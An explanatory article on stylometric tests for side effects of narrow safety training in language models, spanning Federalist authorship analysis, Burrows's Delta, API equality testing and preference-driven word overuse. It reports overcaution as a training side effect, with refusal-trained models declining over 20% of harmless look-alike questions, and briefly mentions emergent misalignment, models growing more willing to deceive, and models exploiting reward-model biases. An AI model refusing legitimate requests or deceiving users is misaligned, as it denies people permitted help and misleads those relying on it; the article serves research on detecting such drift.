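# Changes in writing style as a test for side effects of safety training in language models

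## The question and its basic terms

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continue training a model after it can hold a conversation. Often they want a narrow change, such as making the model refuse a certain kind of request or lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject. The training can also change the model in ways they did not intend. One way to look for these side effects is to compare the model's writing style before and after the training. Stylometry, which measures style by counting features of a text, is best known as a way to identify who wrote something, but it might also serve as a test for these side effects.

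Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about picking locks, then asks the old and new versions the same few hundred cooking questions. The old version's answers average 220 words and the new version's average 170, and the new version uses phrases such as "you may want to" twice as often. Either of two changes could produce these word counts. The model may simply have picked up the short, cautious style of refusals, which would be trivial, or it may have become less willing to help people in general, which the developer would want to know.

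Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, recorded a real case similar to this one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 20,000 ordinary pairs of instruction and answer mixed with 1,000 pairs of harmful request and refusal. During training, they tracked the total probability that the model assigned to a fixed set of refusals. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases, a side effect that did not show in the general quality of the answers. This result comes from one prompt on one small model.

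### Tokens, weights and training

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In its example, a model continuing the words "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Differences in style between models are differences in these probabilities. For example, a cautious model gives "may" a slightly higher probability than a blunt one does, in thousands of places. Because each draw involves chance, it takes many answers to detect the difference.

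A network of simple connected units computes the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the strengths of the connections *weights*, and training adjusts them. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable. After pretraining, the model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a much smaller collection of prompts with exemplary answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model to make answers that the second network scores highly more likely.

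The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this preference stage as largely a matter of style. This complicates any stylistic test, because developers change style on purpose, so a change in style does not by itself indicate a side effect.

*Narrow training* is further training of a finished model on one task, topic or behaviour. Refusal training, for example, pairs requests that the model should decline with polite refusals. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples, yet the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Unlearning* is meant to remove a model's knowledge of certain facts, rather than its willingness to state them, and to leave the model otherwise the same. A *collateral effect* is any change in behaviour outside the domain that the developer meant to change,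 whether or not it does harm.

### How a narrow change reaches unrelated answers

A language model uses the same weights to produce every answer, so it has no separate set for lock-picking that a developer could alter without affecting the weights used for cooking. Barolo explains that standard supervised fine-tuning updates all of the weights. Methods that use fewer resources, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), add a small set of new weights and train only those, but the new weights can also help compute answers on any subject. Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a change in parameters, another name for weights, "can change behavior anywhere".

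The effect is not equally strong everywhere. Lu and colleagues use an approximation for how one training step on a prompt x with answer y affects the probability of that same answer to a different prompt x′:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

The sign ∝ means "is roughly proportional to", and K measures the similarity between the two prompts. It compares how every weight would have to change to alter the model's output on each prompt, rather than comparing the prompts' wording. When the changes are nearly the same, K is large, and a training step on one prompt has nearly the same effect as a step on the other. The approximation assumes small steps, and the analysis covers only the first token of an answer, on the reasoning that the opening largely determines whether the model refuses.

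Harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer, are very similar to truly harmful requests by this measure, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the similarity. As expected, the trained models in the same experiments refused more than 20% of these questions. A question about bread is presumably less similar to harmful requests, in which case the formula predicts a weaker effect, though not necessarily none.

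*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) applies this idea to training on harmful answers. It hypothesizes that new behaviour spreads more to an unrelated prompt when the model's existing representations of that prompt and the training prompts overlap more. This is one candidate explanation for *emergent misalignment*, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

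Stylistic tests are based on the idea that narrow training changes shared weights, which shifts token probabilities even on prompts unrelated to the training. The resulting text has different word frequencies, lengths and hedges, which anyone can count.

A test that counts words requires only the model's answers. Kaplan describes two established ways of detecting a change in a model's tendencies, both of which require more. One is to read the *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally while it handles text. This method is sensitive, but outside evaluators of closed commercial models have no access to the activations. The other is to ask the model questions and have an AI model judge the answers.

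A test based on writing style does not need a list of feared behaviours. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed benchmarks, which score a model along lines their designers chose in advance, are poorly suited to finding changes nobody expected. It also argues that tests with yes-or-no answers can miss differences in how a model elaborates or hedges. Someone using a style test must still decide what to count, because a tally of hedging words will not show that a model has begun to write in longer paragraphs.

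### Style, character and what a shift could mean

*Style* is how a text is written, apart from what it says. It includes the frequencies of common words, length, punctuation, formatting and hedging. *Stylistic drift* is a change in the distribution of these features between two versions of a model that answer the same prompts. The distinction between style and content is workable in practice. *Creative Priming* (2026), a study of training for more original answers, tracked length and the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about the topic. Of the three training methods compared, DARLING produced the largest shift in function words. It also made answers longer and doubled the use of lists. The paper takes this as a sign that much of DARLING's apparent originality was a change of style.

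A model's *character* means its stable tendencies across situations, such as honesty, deference to human oversight or willingness to do harm. The literature does not always separate it from style. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant's character as something that influences surface behaviour as well as apparent values, beliefs and ethics. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) also counts style among the traits that make up a persona, but requires only the values to stay consistent. A person may write formally at work and casually with friends and remain the same person. On this view, a model's style can change considerably without a change in its character. Its character could equally change without a change in style, just as a swindler may keep the tone of an honest salesman.

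One can draw three conclusions of increasing strength from stylistic drift. The weakest is that the model changed at all. A stronger one is that a particular behavior changed, such as the model now cutting its answers short or declining more often. The strongest is that the model's character changed, so that it would deceive a user when its predecessor would have told the truth.

A model can clearly change what it asserts without a matching change in its inner state. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, induced models to take on characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as an Aristotle who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. They checked the models' behaviour and also used probes, which estimate from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Supervised fine-tuning on a role changed what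 the models said but barely changed what they represented as true. Training of the kind that causes emergent misalignment changed those representations broadly. The study concerns beliefs, and values might behave differently, but it gives a good reason not to infer a model's inner state from what it says, and word counts are even less direct evidence.

### Measuring the difference

Researchers often express the gap between two versions of a model as a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

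D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability for the token divided by Q's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the old model opens half of its cooking answers with "Sure" and the new one opens a quarter of them that way. With the new model as P and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.25 × log 0.5 + 0.75 × log 1.5, or about 0.13. Swapping the roles gives about 0.14, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Lambert's intuition for this is that the starting model has a style worth staying close to.

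Researchers disagree about whether a larger divergence means more collateral damage. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much skill the model loses on other tasks. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96, meaning that divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which notes that this evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks, found a correlation of only 0.52 in its own experiments, or about 27% of the variation. In some comparisons, a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting. Both papers measure lost skill, so neither shows whether divergence predicts changes in character.

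Another common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a score ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three answers from the old model have 180, 200 and 220 words, and three from the new model have 150, 170 and 190, the new answer is shorter in eight of the nine possible pairs. Brevity therefore has an AUC of 8/9, or about 0.89, for telling the two models apart.

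By this measure, detecting that a model has changed is close to a solved problem. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in return, and compared the average log probabilities of the candidate tokens over ten repetitions. Across 290 altered versions of five open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.915. A rival test built on algebra questions reached 0.878 and cost over two thousand times as much to run. The one-letter test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although changes made with LoRA were hard for every method they tried. By design, the test does not identify the cause of a change, and a model's response to "x" cannot be used to judge its honesty.

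A detector can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, which is a *false positive*, or miss a real change, which is a *false negative*. If a test raises 3 alarms in 100 checks of an unchanged model and misses 10 of 100 altered models, its false positive rate is 3% and its false negative rate is 10%. Researchers can estimate the false positive rate with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) considers only whether a model has changed, and defines both errors for that question. It also lists a different graphics processor and lower numerical precision among the things that can alter a model's outputs, so a correct alarm may be caused only by new hardware.

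What counts as an error depends on what the test is meant to detect. A company might make 100 updates to a model, of which five make it more willing to deceive users and 95 teach it harmless things like metric units or a house style for headings. If a stylistic test flags all 100 updates and almost never flags an unchanged model, it detects change with no false negatives, but it produces 95 false positives when used to detect deception. A stricter threshold would not help if the harmless updates change the style as much as the harmful ones do, because the AUC for telling the five from the 95 would then be 0.5.

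*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports a real experiment close to this. Two open models were each fine-tuned once on 500 examples from a set of ordinary instructions and once on 500 from a set of harmful questions and answers. The paper's test, which works from model outputs, detected both kinds of fine-tuning within the first pass through the data, so an auditor who saw only the test result could not have told which kind a model had received.

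## Authorship attribution, from the Federalist Papers to language models

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* papers, anonymous essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) used counts of ordinary words to attribute all twelve to Madison. It became the best-known success of *authorship attribution*, the use of stylometry to decide which of several candidates wrote a text. The same methods can tell language models apart and, with some changes, compare two versions of one model.

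### Common words as evidence

Hamilton and Madison both wrote in the ornate style of their day, and measures such as average sentence length could not separate them. Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Some single words, such as "upon", did much better. Hamilton used it about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. Other words were of little use because their rates depended on the subject. "War" is common in an essay on the armed forces and rare in one on voting, whoever the author is. Mosteller and Wallace called such words *contextual* and relied mainly on function words instead.

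They explain with an invented case how a count becomes evidence. Suppose Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times. In a paper of 2,000 words, the expected count λ is then 0.5 for Hamilton and 1 for Madison. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, gives the probability of seeing the word exactly x times:

P(x) = e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

The probability that the paper contains "also" four times is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.0153 if Madison did, so a count of four favours Madison by about 10 to 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies that ratio by the odds a person held before counting. A historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would move to about 100 to 1 for Hamilton, while someone who began with even odds would move to about 10 to 1 for Madison.

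When words occur independently, their ratios multiply, so thirty words that each favour Madison by only 1.5 to 1 would together favour him by about 190,000 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace used 30 words in their main analysis. They found that "may" and "his" cluster in some passages more than the Poisson distribution allows, so they also tried a distribution in which an author's rate of using a word varies from one piece of writing to the next. For one paper, this choice alone changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. A single "upon" in paper No. 58, which appears in the newspaper text but not in a later book edition, cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. After corrections for such problems, the odds for Madison were 80 to 1 for No. 55, the paper with the weakest evidence, and 800 to 1 for the next weakest. The evidence was strong for the other ten.

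In a simpler companion analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose their words and weights using about half of the papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. For the words they had suspected of being most contextual, the gap fell from 1.3 to 0.3, while "upon" continued to separate the authors well. A researcher who screens hundreds of features for changes between two versions of a model should expect similar shrinkage and confirm the changes on fresh answers.

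In the end, very common words such as "to", "of", "by" and "on" worked best. *The Exact Analysis of Text* (Nerbonne, 2007), an introduction to a reissue of the *Federalist* study, repeats the usual explanation that good features are frequent, easy to count and "relatively immune from conscious control". Frequent words appear often enough in a short text to give a stable rate, and a writer still needs words like "of" when the topic changes from armies to elections.

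The first two advantages carry over to language models, but the third does so only in part, because training adjusts the probabilities of all tokens at once, including common words like "of" that a human forger can hardly keep track of. Hedge counts also rely on "may", "might" and "could", whose rates are among the most likely to change with the subject. These are auxiliary verbs, which Mosteller and Wallace found "dangerously contextual", along with pronouns.

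### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler method in 2002, which needs no probability model for each word. One takes the n most frequent words in a collection of texts, called a corpus, and measures how often each occurs in every text. The next step is to standardise these frequencies. If f_i(A) is the frequency of word i in text A, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that word's frequency across the corpus, then

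z_i(A) = (f_i(A) − μ_i) / σ_i

This *z-score* says how many standard deviations text A lies above or below the average text in its use of the word. Burrows's Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|

A smaller Delta means the texts are more alike. To attribute an anonymous text, one computes its Delta to a sample from each candidate and picks the candidate with the lowest value. Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the corpus mean cancels in the subtraction, so the corpus affects the result only through the standard deviations.

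Suppose a developer compares an old and a new version of a model on three words, with these invented rates per 1,000 words:

| Word | Old version | New version | Standard deviation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 52 | 49 | 6 | 0.5 |
| however | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| may | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Delta is (0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5) / 3, or about 1.33. The raw rate of "the" changed most, by three uses per 1,000 words. After standardising, this is a small change because texts vary so much in their use of "the", while the extra 1.2 uses of "however" are a large one. *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015) showed that without standardising, the few most common words dominate the result and words ranked beyond about the hundredth have almost no effect.

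Delta depends on the corpus that supplied the standard deviations. With a corpus half as varied, the Delta of 1.33 between these two versions would be 2.67. To judge whether 1.33 is large, the developer could run a null test that compares batches of the old version's answers with each other. If two batches typically differ by 0.2, then 1.33 is large, but if they typically differ by 1.2, it is close to noise.

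Later variants keep the z-scores but compare them differently. *Cosine Delta* treats each text's z-scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per word and measures the angle between two arrows. Evert and colleagues tested the variants on English, French and German novels, using three novels by each of 25 authors per language. Cosine Delta was the best at grouping the novels by author. It scored above 90% over a wide range of word-list lengths, on a scale where random grouping scores 0. A follow-up paper, *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2017), found that Cosine Delta does better because the angle doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths. The pattern of deviations across many frequent words identifies an author more than the size of those deviations does.

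This advantage can become a drawback when measuring drift. If training doubled all of a model's quirks, so that it overused its favourite words twice as much and avoided others twice as strongly, the new arrow would point in the same direction as the old one. Cosine Delta would be zero even though readers would notice the difference, whereas Burrows's original Delta would detect it.

Delta also works on text from language models. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* (Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya, 2025) used several variants to separate real Russian diaries from imitations, some of which were written by models fine-tuned on one diarist's entries. Classic Delta scored about 0.53 on a similar scale, where 1 is a perfect grouping. A cosine version that counted three-word sequences instead of single words scored about 0.70.

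### When the true author may be missing

Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even when none of the candidates wrote the text. Evert and colleagues note that attribution usually assumes the author is on a fixed list of candidates. That assumption was reasonable for the twelve disputed *Federalist* papers, but paper No. 20, to which Hamilton and Madison are both thought to have contributed, gave mixed results. A comparison of Hamilton with Madison could not identify a third writer, but Mosteller and Wallace suspected one because Madison's notes suggest that he borrowed much of the paper, possibly from the English essayist Sir William Temple.

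*Authorship verification* is the task of deciding whether a particular person wrote a text, without assuming that the author is on a list of candidates. It therefore needs a threshold for how close the text's style must be to that person's. In the evaluation that Stein and Argamon planned for Delta, the program names the nearest author only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns "unknown". Such a program can name the wrong candidate, name someone when the true author is not on the list, or return "unknown" when the true author is on it. A stricter threshold reduces the first two errors and increases the third.

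Detecting drift resembles authorship verification more than attribution, because the old version of the model is the only known author and the test is whether the new answers could have come from it. There is no second candidate for comparison, so the threshold has to be based on how much the old version's own answers vary.

That variation depends heavily on the texts' topic and type. Stein and Argamon conclude from the mathematics of Delta that it should be used only to compare documents of the same type. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, a study of the method on other texts, raises the question of whether to restrict comparisons further, to texts with the same point of view or by authors of the same nationality.

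Programs that judge style can also mistake a change of topic for a change of author. *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on sequences of sentences from Reddit discussions, asking them to mark where the author changed and to disregard topic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring 0.86 on the easiest set and 0.66 on the hardest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. In the hardest set, the author often changed between two sentences of similar meaning. The model was also somewhat more likely to mark a change where the meaning shifted, and this tendency was about twice as strong in the easiest set. This suggests that changes of topic helped it, despite the instruction.

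### Telling language models apart

Language models are easier to tell apart by their writing than Hamilton and Madison. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model, a network that converts a text into a list of numbers, to identify which model wrote an answer. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

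To find out which properties of the text made this possible, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
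| Formatting only, with the text replaced by a marker | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A simple statistical classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases still reached 85.5% accuracy, so word counts alone preserve most of the signal, as Burrows would have predicted. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. Transitional phrases also helped identify models, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

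The result for translation is harder to explain by style alone, since no English function word survives in Chinese. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. Part of the remaining signal could be the order of points or the amount of detail, which translation preserves, and part could be differences in what the models write about. A classifier with high accuracy may therefore be responding to content as well as style. Counts are less sensitive, but they are better for testing whether style has changed because they show exactly what changed.

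Two further experiments show how closely a model's style follows its training examples. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma, two open models from different companies, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, when guessing would give 50%. They also trained copies of one Qwen base model on answers from either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

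A developer should first rule out an innocent explanation for drift. If the examples for a narrow training run came from another language model, the new version may have picked up that model's phrasing. To check, the developer could train a third version on harmless examples from the same source and see how much of the drift appears there too.

Models that share more of their training are harder to tell apart. Accuracy in identifying which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a text was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Two versions of one model can still differ a great deal. Sun and colleagues could distinguish the base version of the smallest Qwen from the version trained to follow instructions 96.8% of the time. Instruction training is far broader than a small correction, so this result is weak evidence of how visible such a correction would be.

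### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Many companies offer language models through an *API*, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. The customer cannot see which model produces the answers. A provider might store the weights at lower precision to save money, or fine-tune the model without telling anyone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat detecting such changes as a *two-sample test*, which compares answers from the genuine model and the API to judge whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The same method can test for drift by comparing answers from the old and new versions of a model.

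Their test relies on a *kernel*, which is a function that scores how similar two answers are. The one they recommend counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. For a kernel k, answers a and a′ from the first model, and answers b and b′ from the second, the distance between the models is

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

E stands for the average over many answers, and MMD for *maximum mean discrepancy*. If two answers from the old version agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two from the new version at 22, and a pair with one from each version at 15, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

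Chance alone can produce a small distance, so the researcher pools all the answers, divides them at random into two groups and computes the distance again. Repeating this many times shows what distances to expect when there is no real difference. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the random ones, the test rejects equality at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, which they altered by reducing numerical precision or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. For less than a dollar each, they then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released.

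Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is their most relevant to side effects. They trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. They infer that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text, and mention that this could matter for unlearning. Researchers have since trained classifiers to identify models that have undergone unlearning from their answers.

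The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that compares only whether two programs pass their tests will detect a change in success rate but miss a change in the style of the comments. If a kernel compared only the number of hedges, a positive result would mean that the amount of hedging had changed. The token-matching kernel detects a wide range of differences, but a positive result doesn't identify which of them occurred.

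*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", services that claim to provide access to well-known models. It compared three of them with the official versions, and also used a separate method that identifies models by their characteristic answers. One provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed detectably from the official models on math competition questions and difficult science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers that were compared. Similarly, a developer who finds no drift in 500 answers about cooking learns little about drift in medical answers.

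### From attribution to drift

Authorship attribution identifies which of several writers produced a text, and it works because each writer's habits stay fairly constant. Mosteller and Wallace could distinguish Hamilton from Madison in essays on different subjects written over a quarter of a century. A test for drift checks whether one writer's habits have changed, so it can't rely on those habits being constant. Anything else that changes the text between the two samples can be mistaken for a change in the model. For example, answers to questions about contracts use different function words from bedtime stories, and an unchanged model will give shorter answers if it is told to be brief. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts and instructions removes most of these problems.

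Two versions of a model can give answers on different subjects even when their prompts are the same. Suppose the old version gives 1,000 answers of 200 words each and uses "I" twice per 1,000 words. The new version writes in the same way, except that it refuses 50 of the requests, each in 40 words that include "I" three times. The 950 ordinary answers contain 380 uses of "I" in 190,000 words, and the refusals add 150 uses in 2,000 words. The overall rate rises to about 2.8 per 1,000 words, an increase of 38%, although the style of the ordinary answers has not changed. A developer who counted the refusals separately would see that they caused the increase.

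Sampling settings can also cause false alarms. They control how the software picks each token, for instance whether it always takes the most probable one or draws at random. Their effect is hard to detect in a single answer. In the preprint of *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier distinguished two settings of the same model with at most 59.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But over 1,000 independent answers, that accuracy would give 596 correct guesses instead of the 500 expected by chance, a gap of about six standard deviations. A drift test that pools thousands of answers could therefore report a change when an engineer had only adjusted a setting.

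Even an easily detected change may not matter to users. Gao and colleagues took pairs of Llama versions, such as a commercial service and a copy stored at lower precision, and compared the distance between them with the difference in how many programming problems they solved. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in that difference. Some pairs were far apart although both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one such pair, a commercial service wrote incorrect code, while a lower-precision copy of the same model produced nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a string of exclamation marks. The distance showed only that the two differed, so someone had to read the answers, or have a language model describe them, to learn how.

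## How preference training changes word choice, length and hedging

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became much more common in scientific papers. This was probably because scientists had begun to write with language models, which overuse these words. Pretraining alone should make a model use "delve" about as often as people do, so researchers suspected *preference training*, the stage that adjusts a model towards answers people like better. Its methods include RLHF and the simpler direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate network to score them.

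### Where the overused words come from

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the *base* version of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, which has had only pretraining, with the *instruct* version, which has also been trained to follow instructions and gone through DPO. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest, which produced over two million words from each. The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the instruct model used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

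This places the cause after pretraining, but not necessarily in DPO, because the instruct model has also had instruction and safety training. Juzek and Ward tested whether raters prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched in length and content, with many of the suspect words in one version and few in the other. They left out "delve" and other words already notorious as signs of AI. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters there. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favored the version with more of the suspect words.

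That result is consistent with a slight preference but doesn't establish one. It is statistically significant if the ratings are independent, but each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave an estimate of 0.524, which they reported as highly significant, but they tested it against zero rather than 0.5, the value expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", raters chose it 46.6% of the time.

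Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts from 2012 to 2021. Raw counts can mislead when a few texts repeat one word. In the earlier study, "radar" appeared to rise by 2,590% because several abstracts were about radar. The new study took a window of 50 tokens from each text and recorded only whether a word appeared in it. If H, B and I are the shares of human, base and instruct windows that contain the word, its overuse by the instruct model is I − H. The part that arose after the base stage is

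TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

TPS stands for *Triangulated Preference Shift*. If a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows, its TPS is the 8-point gap between instruct and base minus the 2-point gap between base and human, or 6 percentage points. If the word appeared in 18% of base windows instead, its TPS would be 2 − 8 = −6 percentage points.

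On average, the instruct models overused "suggest" by 9.3 points, but the base models already overused it by 9.6, so later training did not cause the overuse. Later training did contribute to the overuse of "furthermore", which was 7.7 points with a TPS of 7.5. The biggest shifts were in function words such as "these" and "to", the kind of word used to identify Madison's writing. In five of the six families, the instruct model was closer to human usage overall than the base model. But when Juzek and colleagues looked only at nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the instruct model was further away in four of the six.

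The two studies' measures detect different changes. A word used 51 times per million would appear in only about 0.25% of 50-token windows, so the new score would barely reflect the rise of "nuanced", even though the word's rate grew more than eightyfold. A drift test should therefore report both ratios and differences. Both studies cover only scientific English. Despite its name, the TPS cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction training, because the instruct models have had both.

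### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In RLHF, the network that learns to predict raters' choices is called a *reward model*. In the usual formula, if raters choose answer A over answer B with probability p, the gap between their rewards is log(p / (1 − p)). A preference of 52.4% gives a gap of only about 0.1. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for where training on these rewards would end:

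π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π is the trained model's, R is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap / β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. With β at 0.1, a preference of 52.4% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. With β at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in their training, it multiplies them by about 120, so a style found in one answer in 1,000 would then appear in about 11% of answers. Real training stops short of this end point, but the formula shows how a preference too slight for any rater to notice can make a style much more common.

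The habit spreads because the reward model scores answers on every topic. If its score rises whenever "furthermore" appears, training reinforces the word in recipes as well as in scientific abstracts. The habit can also spread to prompts that weren't in the training, because the language model uses the same weights for them. The mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers in 2026 are a more conspicuous example of a habit spreading.

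Preference training can reinforce a stylistic feature even if raters don't like the feature itself. If careful answers tend to be both correct and full of transitions, the reward model may learn to reward the transitions. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proves, for a simplified class of models, that standard preference training picks up such incidental features even with unlimited data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding less than 1% of biased examples to a balanced set of preferences was enough to strongly bias reward models toward particular formats, and the language models trained on them then exploited that bias. A developer who read 100 examples from the combined set would expect to find at most one biased example.

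### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences, then grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in steps of 20 tokens. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, the reward should have risen within each group.

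| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the earlier model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when the reward was for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those from ordinary RLHF, although the judges were OpenAI models standing in for people and may have favoured long answers themselves. Rewarding length evidently changed other features of style too. On web questions, answers from the model rewarded for length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers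 from the earlier model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%.

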